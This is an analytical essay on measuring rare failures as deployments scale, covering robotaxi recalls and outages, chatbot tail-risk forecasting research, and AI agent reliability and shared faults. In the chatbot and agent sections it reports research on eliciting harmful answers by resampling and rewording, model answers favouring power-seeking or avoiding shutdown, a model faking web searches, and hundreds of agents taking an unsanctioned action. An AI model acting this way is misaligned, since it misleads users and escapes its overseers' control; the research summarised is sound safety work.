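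The objection is strongest against a company that relies on test miles alone. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven some distance without failure has a 95% chance of driving another nineteenth of that distance without failure, so each stage can add only about 5% to the record. Growing from 1 million miles to 100 million would take 90 stages. With a 5% chance of failure in each stage, the chance of getting through all 90 is only 1%. But if the assessor starts out 92% confident that the cars have no dangerous fault, the chance of getting through every stage is at least 92%, however many there are.

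Bloomfield and Rushby reply that bootstrapping is sound when it starts from justified prior confidence, and they say Koopman accepts this. With the tenfold multiplier they derive from 95% prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing supports 100,000 hours of service, perhaps a small fleet's first year. Five such steps would take the fleet past a billion hours.

They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the risk is acceptable from the start and the estimate falls as experience accumulates. They compare it to a British principle under which an operator shows that a risk is tolerable and then makes it as low as reasonably practicable. However, pedestrians and other drivers didn't choose to be early users, and they have to rely on somebody else to check that the company's confidence is justified.

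Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that a company might deploy cars whose expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, provided that feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty. In his talk, Koopman suggested bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on test driving. According to Bishop and colleagues, he advocates that engineers keep updating the safety case, using both accidents and warning signs such as near misses.

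The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can justify enough confidence before the first car drives without a human. Developers may be able to do so for a self-driving truck in a closed mine or for an airliner, and in those cases Bloomfield and Rushby are right. Their reply is weaker for robotaxis, because they also argue that nobody understands learned software well enough to rule out faults. Developers can also be badly wrong about conventional software. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

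A company can remove some of the risk from the first stage by testing with a human driver on board. For the test record to be relevant to driverless operation, the company would have to count every takeover that prevented a crash as a mishap.

### When old miles stop counting

The formula for the horizon also assumes the chance of a mishap on each trip stays the same. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold in mines and factories, where operators avoid changing critical software, but not for cars on public roads, which get frequent upgrades. They say earlier miles can still count if the company shows that an update did not make the car less safe.

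It is hard to show that miles driven with earlier software count as evidence about the current version, as a fault in Waymo's software illustrates. A car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again to avoid blocking the bus, while the bus's lights were still flashing. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 driving systems to fix this. Waymo owns its cars and can do such a recall by updating their software remotely. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) reports that the recall covered software starting with the release of 20 August 2025, so miles driven with earlier versions probably provided no evidence about this fault.

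Waymo's update didn't end the violations either. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least five more afterward, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

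A fleet's safety record may not hold in new weather, even if the software hasn't changed. Miles driven on dry roads in Phoenix couldn't have shown how Waymo's cars would respond to a flooded road. In April 2026, two empty Waymo cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, about two weeks apart. A creek swept the second one away, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

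New kinds of road have caused more persistent trouble. Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. By June 2026, its cars had driven onto closed freeways at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway trips in May and resumed them in July after changing the software. On 5 November, three of its cars entered roadworks on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day, on a different freeway, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

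California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". The DMV noted that incidents in construction zones had recurred after corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Its published crash comparison covers 271 million miles but excludes freeways, so it couldn't have shown whether the cars were ready for freeway driving.

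Throwing away all earlier miles after every change would be wasteful, though. In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, proposed a way to keep part of their value. In their example, a car with a winter record continues to drive in the same city in summer, with the same software. They measure driving in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

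- There is an 80% chance that the car fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is an 80% chance that the same is true of summer scenarios.
- There is a 90% chance that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. Weather and traffic data support this, because 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so each winter scenario counts for about an eighth of a summer one. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it can't rule out that the car fails more often in summer.

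The example works because the car moves to easier conditions. A company that moves its cars from dry cities to ones with floods or snow could hardly claim 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also leave software updates to future work, and these may be the most frequent change robotaxis undergo.

### When many cars fail together

Adding up vehicle-months treats each car as a separate trial, which can fail badly when one event affects a whole city. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stopped many Waymo cars and snarled traffic, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The cars may have been following their rules, since an industry source quoted in the Chinese news site FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) said that dead traffic lights had triggered a rule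 to stop in place. Stopping can be reasonable when one car cannot handle a situation, but many cars that stop at once can block the streets, and an engineer who assessed each car's stopping rule separately would miss this.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with cars passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries.

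Baidu hadn't published a cause by September, when FintecDaily reported that the company had resumed service in parts of the city. According to an unofficial account in 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), also in Chinese, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's central computers, which triggered a rule to stop in place, and several following vehicles ran into the stopped cars.

According to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan. When 100 of them stopped at once, Baidu's cars had driven over 190 million kilometres without a human safety driver. Independent breakdowns would almost never stop that many cars together. If a lost connection was the cause, the relevant measure of exposure was how long the central service had been running, as on the Cambrian railway line, rather than the distance driven.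 Adding cars increases that distance without providing more evidence about the next outage.

A confidence horizon for such events should therefore be measured in calendar time. If the central service has run for two years without an outage and k is 5, the horizon is ten years, whether the fleet has 100 cars or 10,000. An outage does more harm in a larger fleet, so the operator of a larger fleet needs a stricter limit on the chance of one.

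The faults in Waymo's recalls were present in the whole fleet but had local triggers. Regulators estimated that all 3,791 cars in the flood recall had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It would therefore be a mistake to treat the first failure as a problem with one car. The two cars in San Antonio still failed separately, on different days, so engineers can forecast the number of failures from exposure, as the FAA did for the 737 MAX.

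Roadworks are an intermediate case, because cars that take the same route meet the same trigger. When three cars entered one closure on 5 November, it was closer to one software failure than to three independent ones. In April 2024, a Waymo car pulled over in a closed area on a San Francisco freeway ramp, and other vehicles followed it in. Six Waymo cars got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

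Successes can cluster in the same way. If 100 cars pass the same roadworks safely, the record gains 100 successes but mostly shows that the software can handle one set of roadworks. A horizon calculated from vehicle-months would then be too long.

Larger fleets also meet rare situations more often. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of oddities into real problems. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, although its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

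A company that controls every car can restrict its fleet quickly, but fixing the fault is harder. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather on the day of the second San Antonio flood, and in November it stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that Koopman told Business Insider the question is whether companies can fix problems as fast as they find them, and that they hadn't managed to with floods and roadworks. If repairs take months or don't work the first time, a growing fleet will accumulate more exposure to each known fault before it is fixed. A growth limit should therefore take account of how long repairs have taken, as well as how many miles the fleet has driven without a mishap.

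## Chatbots: rare outputs across billions of requests

ChatGPT, a chatbot run by the American company OpenAI, receives 271 million requests in under three hours, while Waymo's cars took years to drive that many miles without a human driver. Each request is a demand, so a chatbot's exposure is the number of requests it handles. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports about 2.5 billion messages a day from over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. That was up from 1 billion a day in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. Exposure also grows faster than the number of users because, according to OpenAI, people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

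### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 requests drawn at random from real traffic and finds no bad outputs. At 95% confidence, the rate of bad outputs is below about 3 in 10,000 requests. At a billion requests a day, a rate near that limit would produce about 300,000 bad outputs a day.

If the true rate is 10^-8, the chatbot will produce ten bad outputs a day, but the test has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. The table shows that as the failure rate falls, the test quickly becomes unlikely to find failures that are still common in service.

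| True rate per request | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal it | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Bad outputs a day at 1 billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 99.995% | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 3 × 10^-4 | 95% | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 10^-5 | 10% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^-6 | 1% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 10^-8 | 0.01% | 300 million | 10 |

The risk to each user is tiny at the lowest of these rates, 10^-8 bad outputs per message. The average ChatGPT user in mid-2025 sent about 25 messages a week, and at that rate would see a bad output about once in 77,000 years.

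An airliner type takes decades to fly enough hours to confirm that it meets its target, but a chatbot with a billion requests a day would handle the 300 million in the last row in about seven hours. However, somebody has to recognise the bad replies, which are harder to notice than plane crashes because only the user may ever see them. An automatic checker that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 would flag 100,000 good replies a day along with the ten bad ones.

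These calculations also treat every request as equally likely to produce a bad output. Most requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet help, have almost no chance of producing anything dangerous, but a few have a much higher chance.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that a test is too small to reveal. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A language model usually picks each word of its reply partly at random, so the same query can get different replies. The researchers call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour the query's elicitation probability. If a model refuses a dangerous question 999 times in 1,000 and answers it once, the elicitation probability is 0.001. Someone who asked once would probably see a refusal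 and no sign of the remaining risk.

If a model gives one reply to each of n queries, with elicitation probabilities p1 to pn, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

Suppose 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output and one query has a 50% chance. Nearly all the risk comes from that one query, since the other 999 together add about 0.1%. A larger deployment is more likely to include such a query, so the largest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries even if the model stays the same.

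A test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to include the riskiest query in 100,000, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, says that the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. If S is the fraction of queries scoring above ψ, then for high scores

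ln S = aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They then set S to 1/n to find the score that one query in n should reach, and convert that score back into a probability. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks the logarithm of that probability by the same proportion.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, the forecasts are as follows.

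| Number of queries | Largest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no bad outputs. But the riskiest of a million queries would produce a bad output about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues expect elicitation probabilities to follow this pattern, by analogy with the way language models' errors fall as training increases. They don't prove it, so confidence in the method has to come from how accurate its predictions are.

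### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests to generate 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. The queries were designed to draw out information about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which hadn't yet been trained to act as assistants. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000.

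The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors. An error of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of using only the highest.

| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Largest elicitation probability | 50 times | 240 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
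| Chance of at least one bad output | 20 times | 330 times |

The forecasts in the last row start from 1,000 queries and extend to as many as 500,000. Jones and colleagues simulated the 500,000 by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries.

A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the average error, which was a factor of 50. Forecasts of the largest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

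In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a more realistic experiment, they took at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched the replies for a keyword. Their forecasts of the largest probability in that experiment were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average.

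Another set of experiments involved no attempt at misuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set a model up as, say, a medical or sales assistant. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model elsewhere. Estimates of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when responding freely.

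### When users don't behave like the test

All these forecasts assume that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool, so they measured the effect of scale alone. The forecasts also assume that ten scores are enough to estimate the slope of the line and that the test is large enough to reach the part where the line is straight.

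The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The paper says the method should work there with "slightly more extrapolation", which seems optimistic. In the example above, a query with an even chance of success should turn up once in about 2.4 billion queries. If the riskiest of the 1,000 test queries had a probability of 0.006% instead of 0.01%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, the forecast would become one in about 33 billion.

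Many forecasts don't need to extend that far, because n includes only queries of the kind tested. If one ChatGPT message in a million asks about dangerous chemicals, there are 2,500 such messages a day, so a forecast for 90,000 queries covers more than a month.

Malicious users are a more serious problem, because they change their behaviour in response to the model. Someone who gets a refusal can ask again, and a query that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. They can also reword the query, keep whatever works and publish it. A query that would have appeared once in a billion requests could then arrive thousands of times a day.

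Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that getting a harmful answer takes little skill. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 random replies to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

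Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each question in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the model being tested. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it raised Phi-4's chance of giving one from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3, a 300-million-fold increase. A test of only the original wording would not have predicted how the model responded when users asked the question in their own words.

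Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecasts on live queries after release. This would help if people's habits changed gradually, but it would protect less against a published trick, which could spread before the developer had measured it.

### Later work

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples when the probability is small. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer by altering a model so that it often gives harmful replies, sampling from the altered model and correcting for the difference. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model counts as one-thousandth of a reply. The method also removes the need for Jones and colleagues' fixed sentence, but it requires access to the model's weights.

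They also used their estimates to forecast the riskiest query in a set they hadn't examined, with good results. But the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and both probably contained rewordings of the same questions. Jones and colleagues' own experiments were a harder test of extrapolation.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would give bad replies, then checked the forecasts against real traffic after its release. To make the forecasts, they took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply and counted the bad replies with automatic graders. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate.

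The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, one of the models studied, was 21 times too low. The researchers predicted that the model would use a web browser tool as a calculator, while appearing to have done a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have put the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

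This suggests that past queries are a fair guide to ordinary use a few months later. It provides little evidence about attackers, or about a new model whose abilities lead people to use it differently. For many kinds of bad reply, the rate hardly changed between models, and overall the forecasts did no better than assuming no change.

Williams and colleagues can't measure the rarest failures this way. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. It would have about a 10% chance of appearing. Developers still need to extrapolate to such failures or search for them deliberately.

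Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare outputs in stages. If each stage keeps the prompts that gave the worst tenth of results and tries similar ones, six stages reach outputs with a probability of one in a million. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long replies. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often such replies occur in service.

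### Conversations about suicide

Only a small share of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but the total is large because so many people use it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that 0.15% of roughly 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05% is 1.25 million messages a day.

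These figures describe the people who use ChatGPT and don't measure how often it gives them bad replies. OpenAI points out that any large population includes people in distress. The number of bad replies depends on what share of the 1.25 million messages get one. A share of 1% would mean 12,500 bad replies a day, and 0.1% would mean 1,250.

OpenAI doesn't give that share. It estimates that new safeguards and an improved model reduced the rate of replies that fall short of its standards by 65%. It reports that the new model met those standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, up from 77% for the previous model. OpenAI chose these conversations for their high chance of causing a failure, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to replies to suicidal users in general.

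The failure rate in the difficult test fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%, which is close to the 65% reduction estimated for real traffic. That agreement may be a coincidence. Williams and colleagues later found that OpenAI's difficult tests predicted the direction of change only 54% of the time for kinds of prohibited content whose rates in real traffic had changed by at least half. Their simulations of ordinary traffic predicted it correctly 92% of the time.

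Random tests would be a poor way to check these replies, because only about five in 10,000 random messages would come from people showing signs of suicidal thoughts. If a developer instead tested 10,000 typical messages from such people and found no bad replies, it could be 95% confident that the share of bad replies was below 3 × 10^-4, or fewer than 375 a day. The same result on 10,000 random messages would only show that there were fewer than 750,000 bad replies a day.

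Those messages are also difficult to find, because a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 1,000 would raise 2.5 million false alarms a day, twice the number of messages it was meant to find. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing too many people at risk. It also says that when ChatGPT fails to block content it should have blocked, the reason is usually that the detector rated the content as less serious than it was.

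Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as a bad reply. Clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, a claim that fewer than one reply in 10,000 is bad would depend heavily on who graded the replies.

### Many small harms against one large one

Most bad chatbot replies do far less damage than a plane crash, but there can be very many of them. The calculator deception that Williams and colleagues measured is minor, yet at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies, it would occur 352,000 times in a billion.

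Bloomfield and Rushby compare distressed chatbot users with an AI-controlled chemical plant. To put hypothetical numbers on their comparison, suppose the chatbot causes a million episodes of mild distress a year and the plant has one accident that injures 20 people. If harms add up, the two cause equal harm when one injury is as bad as 50,000 episodes of distress. Someone who thinks an injury is worse than that should worry more about the plant.

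The case for adding up harms is that otherwise a company could do any amount of damage by spreading it thinly enough. But an injured person suffers something that no mildly distressed user does, and one user's distress doesn't get worse when a million others feel it too. Chatbot users also get some benefit from the product, which the plant's neighbours may not. Bloomfield and Rushby consider how risks and benefits are divided central to what a society will tolerate, and they also distinguish permanent harms from those people can recover from.

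A simple sum can also understate small harms. Bloomfield and Rushby mention slow damage such as declining trust in institutions. Billions of misleading answers might noticeably reduce that trust, even though a single one would not. An average can also hide serious cases. If one episode of distress in 100,000 contributed to a suicide attempt, the million episodes would include ten such cases, even if most were mild.

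Aviation avoids such a sum by setting a separate limit for each level of severity, and it allows a minor failure condition to occur a million times as often as a catastrophic one. Chatbot developers could do the same, but they would need different numbers. At a billion requests a day, a catastrophe rate of 10^-9 per request would mean one catastrophe a day, and one a decade would require a rate of about 3 × 10^-13. Keeping aviation's ratio of a million to one would then allow only about 270 minor harms a day. The calculator habit alone would exceed that limit in fewer than 800,000 replies.

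Few people would demand a limit that strict for a trivial deception, so developers and regulators have to decide how many harms of each severity they will accept. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as a social and political decision, and want AI companies to describe the risks clearly enough for others to take part in it.

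## AI agents: long runs, shared faults and the assurance asked of them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing whatever breaks. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so an agent's chance of success depends on how long the task is.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses this as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Agents are usually several times faster when they succeed.

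### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 0.5^(t / T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps that all had to succeed, and if agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Setting S to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

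T80 = T50 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 × T50

The early data roughly fitted this formula. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Across models, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula predicts that they are about three times shorter.

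Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-rate model much worse. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Given that 50% horizon, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Given the 80% horizon instead, it predicts a 50% horizon of 84 minutes and a 9% chance of completing a task of 4 hours 49 minutes.

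### What the misfit implies

The failure rate may fall as a task goes on. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for this reason. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and the failure rate falls over time if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 but still too long. Ord had expected its k to be nearer the human value and was puzzled when the estimate came out like those of other agents.

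The misfit could also arise because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose that an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is 21 minutes on 30% of tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Across both groups, it would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, matching both figures for Opus 4.5.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence that tasks differ in how likely a model is to succeed at them. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times.

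An operator would want to know which explanation is right. If the failure rate falls during a task, most of the risk is near the start of each run. If some tasks are much harder than others, the operator can reduce failures by not giving the agent the harder ones.

METR's curves can't settle this. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that a curve of the type METR uses could come from a mix of constant rates whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. Zhao suggests looking at repeated runs instead. If an agent fails at a constant rate r on a particular task of length t, its chance of succeeding twice is e^(−rt) × e^(−rt) = e^(−2rt), the same as its chance of succeeding once on an equally hard task twice as long. Across a mix of tasks, it should therefore complete one-hour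 tasks twice in a row as often as it completes two-hour tasks once.

In METR's older data, the five leading models repeated their successes more often than that, which suggests a failure rate that rises during a task. But in the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer, and Zhao recommends experiments that vary the length of the same task.

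Some of the misfit may be noise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the lower end, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR (2026) also warns that because it fits one simple curve to all task lengths, better results on long tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon. A week later, METR (2026) introduced a larger test suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Stronger models soon exceeded the range of that suite too, and since May METR has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

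The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. All the curves in the table give Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The mix of easier and harder tasks above | 27 minutes | 1 minute |
| METR's type of curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull, with k at 0.48 to match both horizons | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

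The 99% horizons differ by a factor of 100. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. Safety-critical work requires reliability well above 99%.

### From failed tasks to harm

Most failed tasks only leave somebody with wrong or unfinished work, but an agent can also do harm by succeeding, for instance if a criminal asks it to break into a computer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that hazards may come from what a system can do rather than from its failures. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent is safer, and may mean it can do more damage.

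The rate of harm from failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that are harmful. For trains, that share is low because they usually stop safely when something fails. If an AI agent's failure rate is constant, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes means 0.14 failures per hour of human work. To cause harm less than once in a billion such hours, fewer than one failure in 140 million could be harmful, and nobody has measured that share for AI agents.

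The unit of exposure should also be chosen carefully. An agent that runs day and night at five times human speed does about 44,000 hours of human work a year, more than 20 times what one employee does. A limit on harmful failures per hour of human work would therefore allow the agent more than 20 times as many failures a year as the employee.

Dividing a long task into short ones can help if somebody checks each piece before the agent builds on it. At the constant rate above, about 13 of 100 separate one-hour tasks would fail, while a single 100-hour task would almost certainly fail. However, faults that build up over a long run, such as the counter overflow in the Boeing 787, don't show up in short tasks.

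### Many copies of one model

Copies of one model share its faults, so a bad update or a misleading message can affect many agents at once. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the same unsanctioned action.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, worked out what a shared fault does to the risk of a large fleet. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. In the simplest version of their model, the harm that agent k causes in one period is

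L_k = M × B + ξ_k

B is 1 if a common shock occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the harm the shock adds per agent. ξ_k is the harm from agent k's independent failures, and its average is μ.

They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst periods, here the worst 5%. As the fleet grows, the independent harms average out to μ, but the shock still affects every agent. If p is no more than 5%, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

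M × p / 0.05 + μ

In their example, M is 1, p is 3% and μ is 0.15. The worst 5% of periods consist of the 3% with a shock, when each agent causes an average harm of 1.15, and another 2% without one, when the average is 0.15. The average across these worst periods is 0.6 × 1.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.75, about four times the expected harm of 0.18. Adding agents cannot bring this figure below 0.75, although it would bring it down to 0.15 if there were no shocks.

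That figure is per agent, so total harm still grows with the size of the fleet. In a period with a shock, 10,000 agents would cause about 11,500 units of harm, compared with 1,500 in an ordinary period.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that one shock affects the whole fleet. The proof doesn't establish whether real agents face such a shock, or how often. Nagaraj and Lee say that their parameters are illustrative and that estimating real ones is an open problem.

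They also consider irreversible acts, such as deleting a database that has no backup. Suppose that a fraction g of agents is exposed to the shock. An exposed agent commits the act with probability φ during a shock, and every agent does so with probability φ0 at other times. A preventive control removes a fraction c of the increase. If each act does one unit of harm, the expected shortfall per agent in a large fleet is

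φ0 + g × (φ − φ0) × (1 − c) × p / 0.05

The table uses their values of 0.5 for φ, 0.01 for φ0 and 3% for p.

| Measure | Expected shortfall per agent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.304 |
| Review after the act | 0.304 |
| Only 10% of agents exposed | 0.039 |
| Control that prevents 90% of the increase | 0.039 |
| Both of the last two | 0.013 |

Reviewing an irreversible act afterwards cannot undo the harm, so safeguards have to stop the act beforehand, for example by denying agents permission to delete databases.

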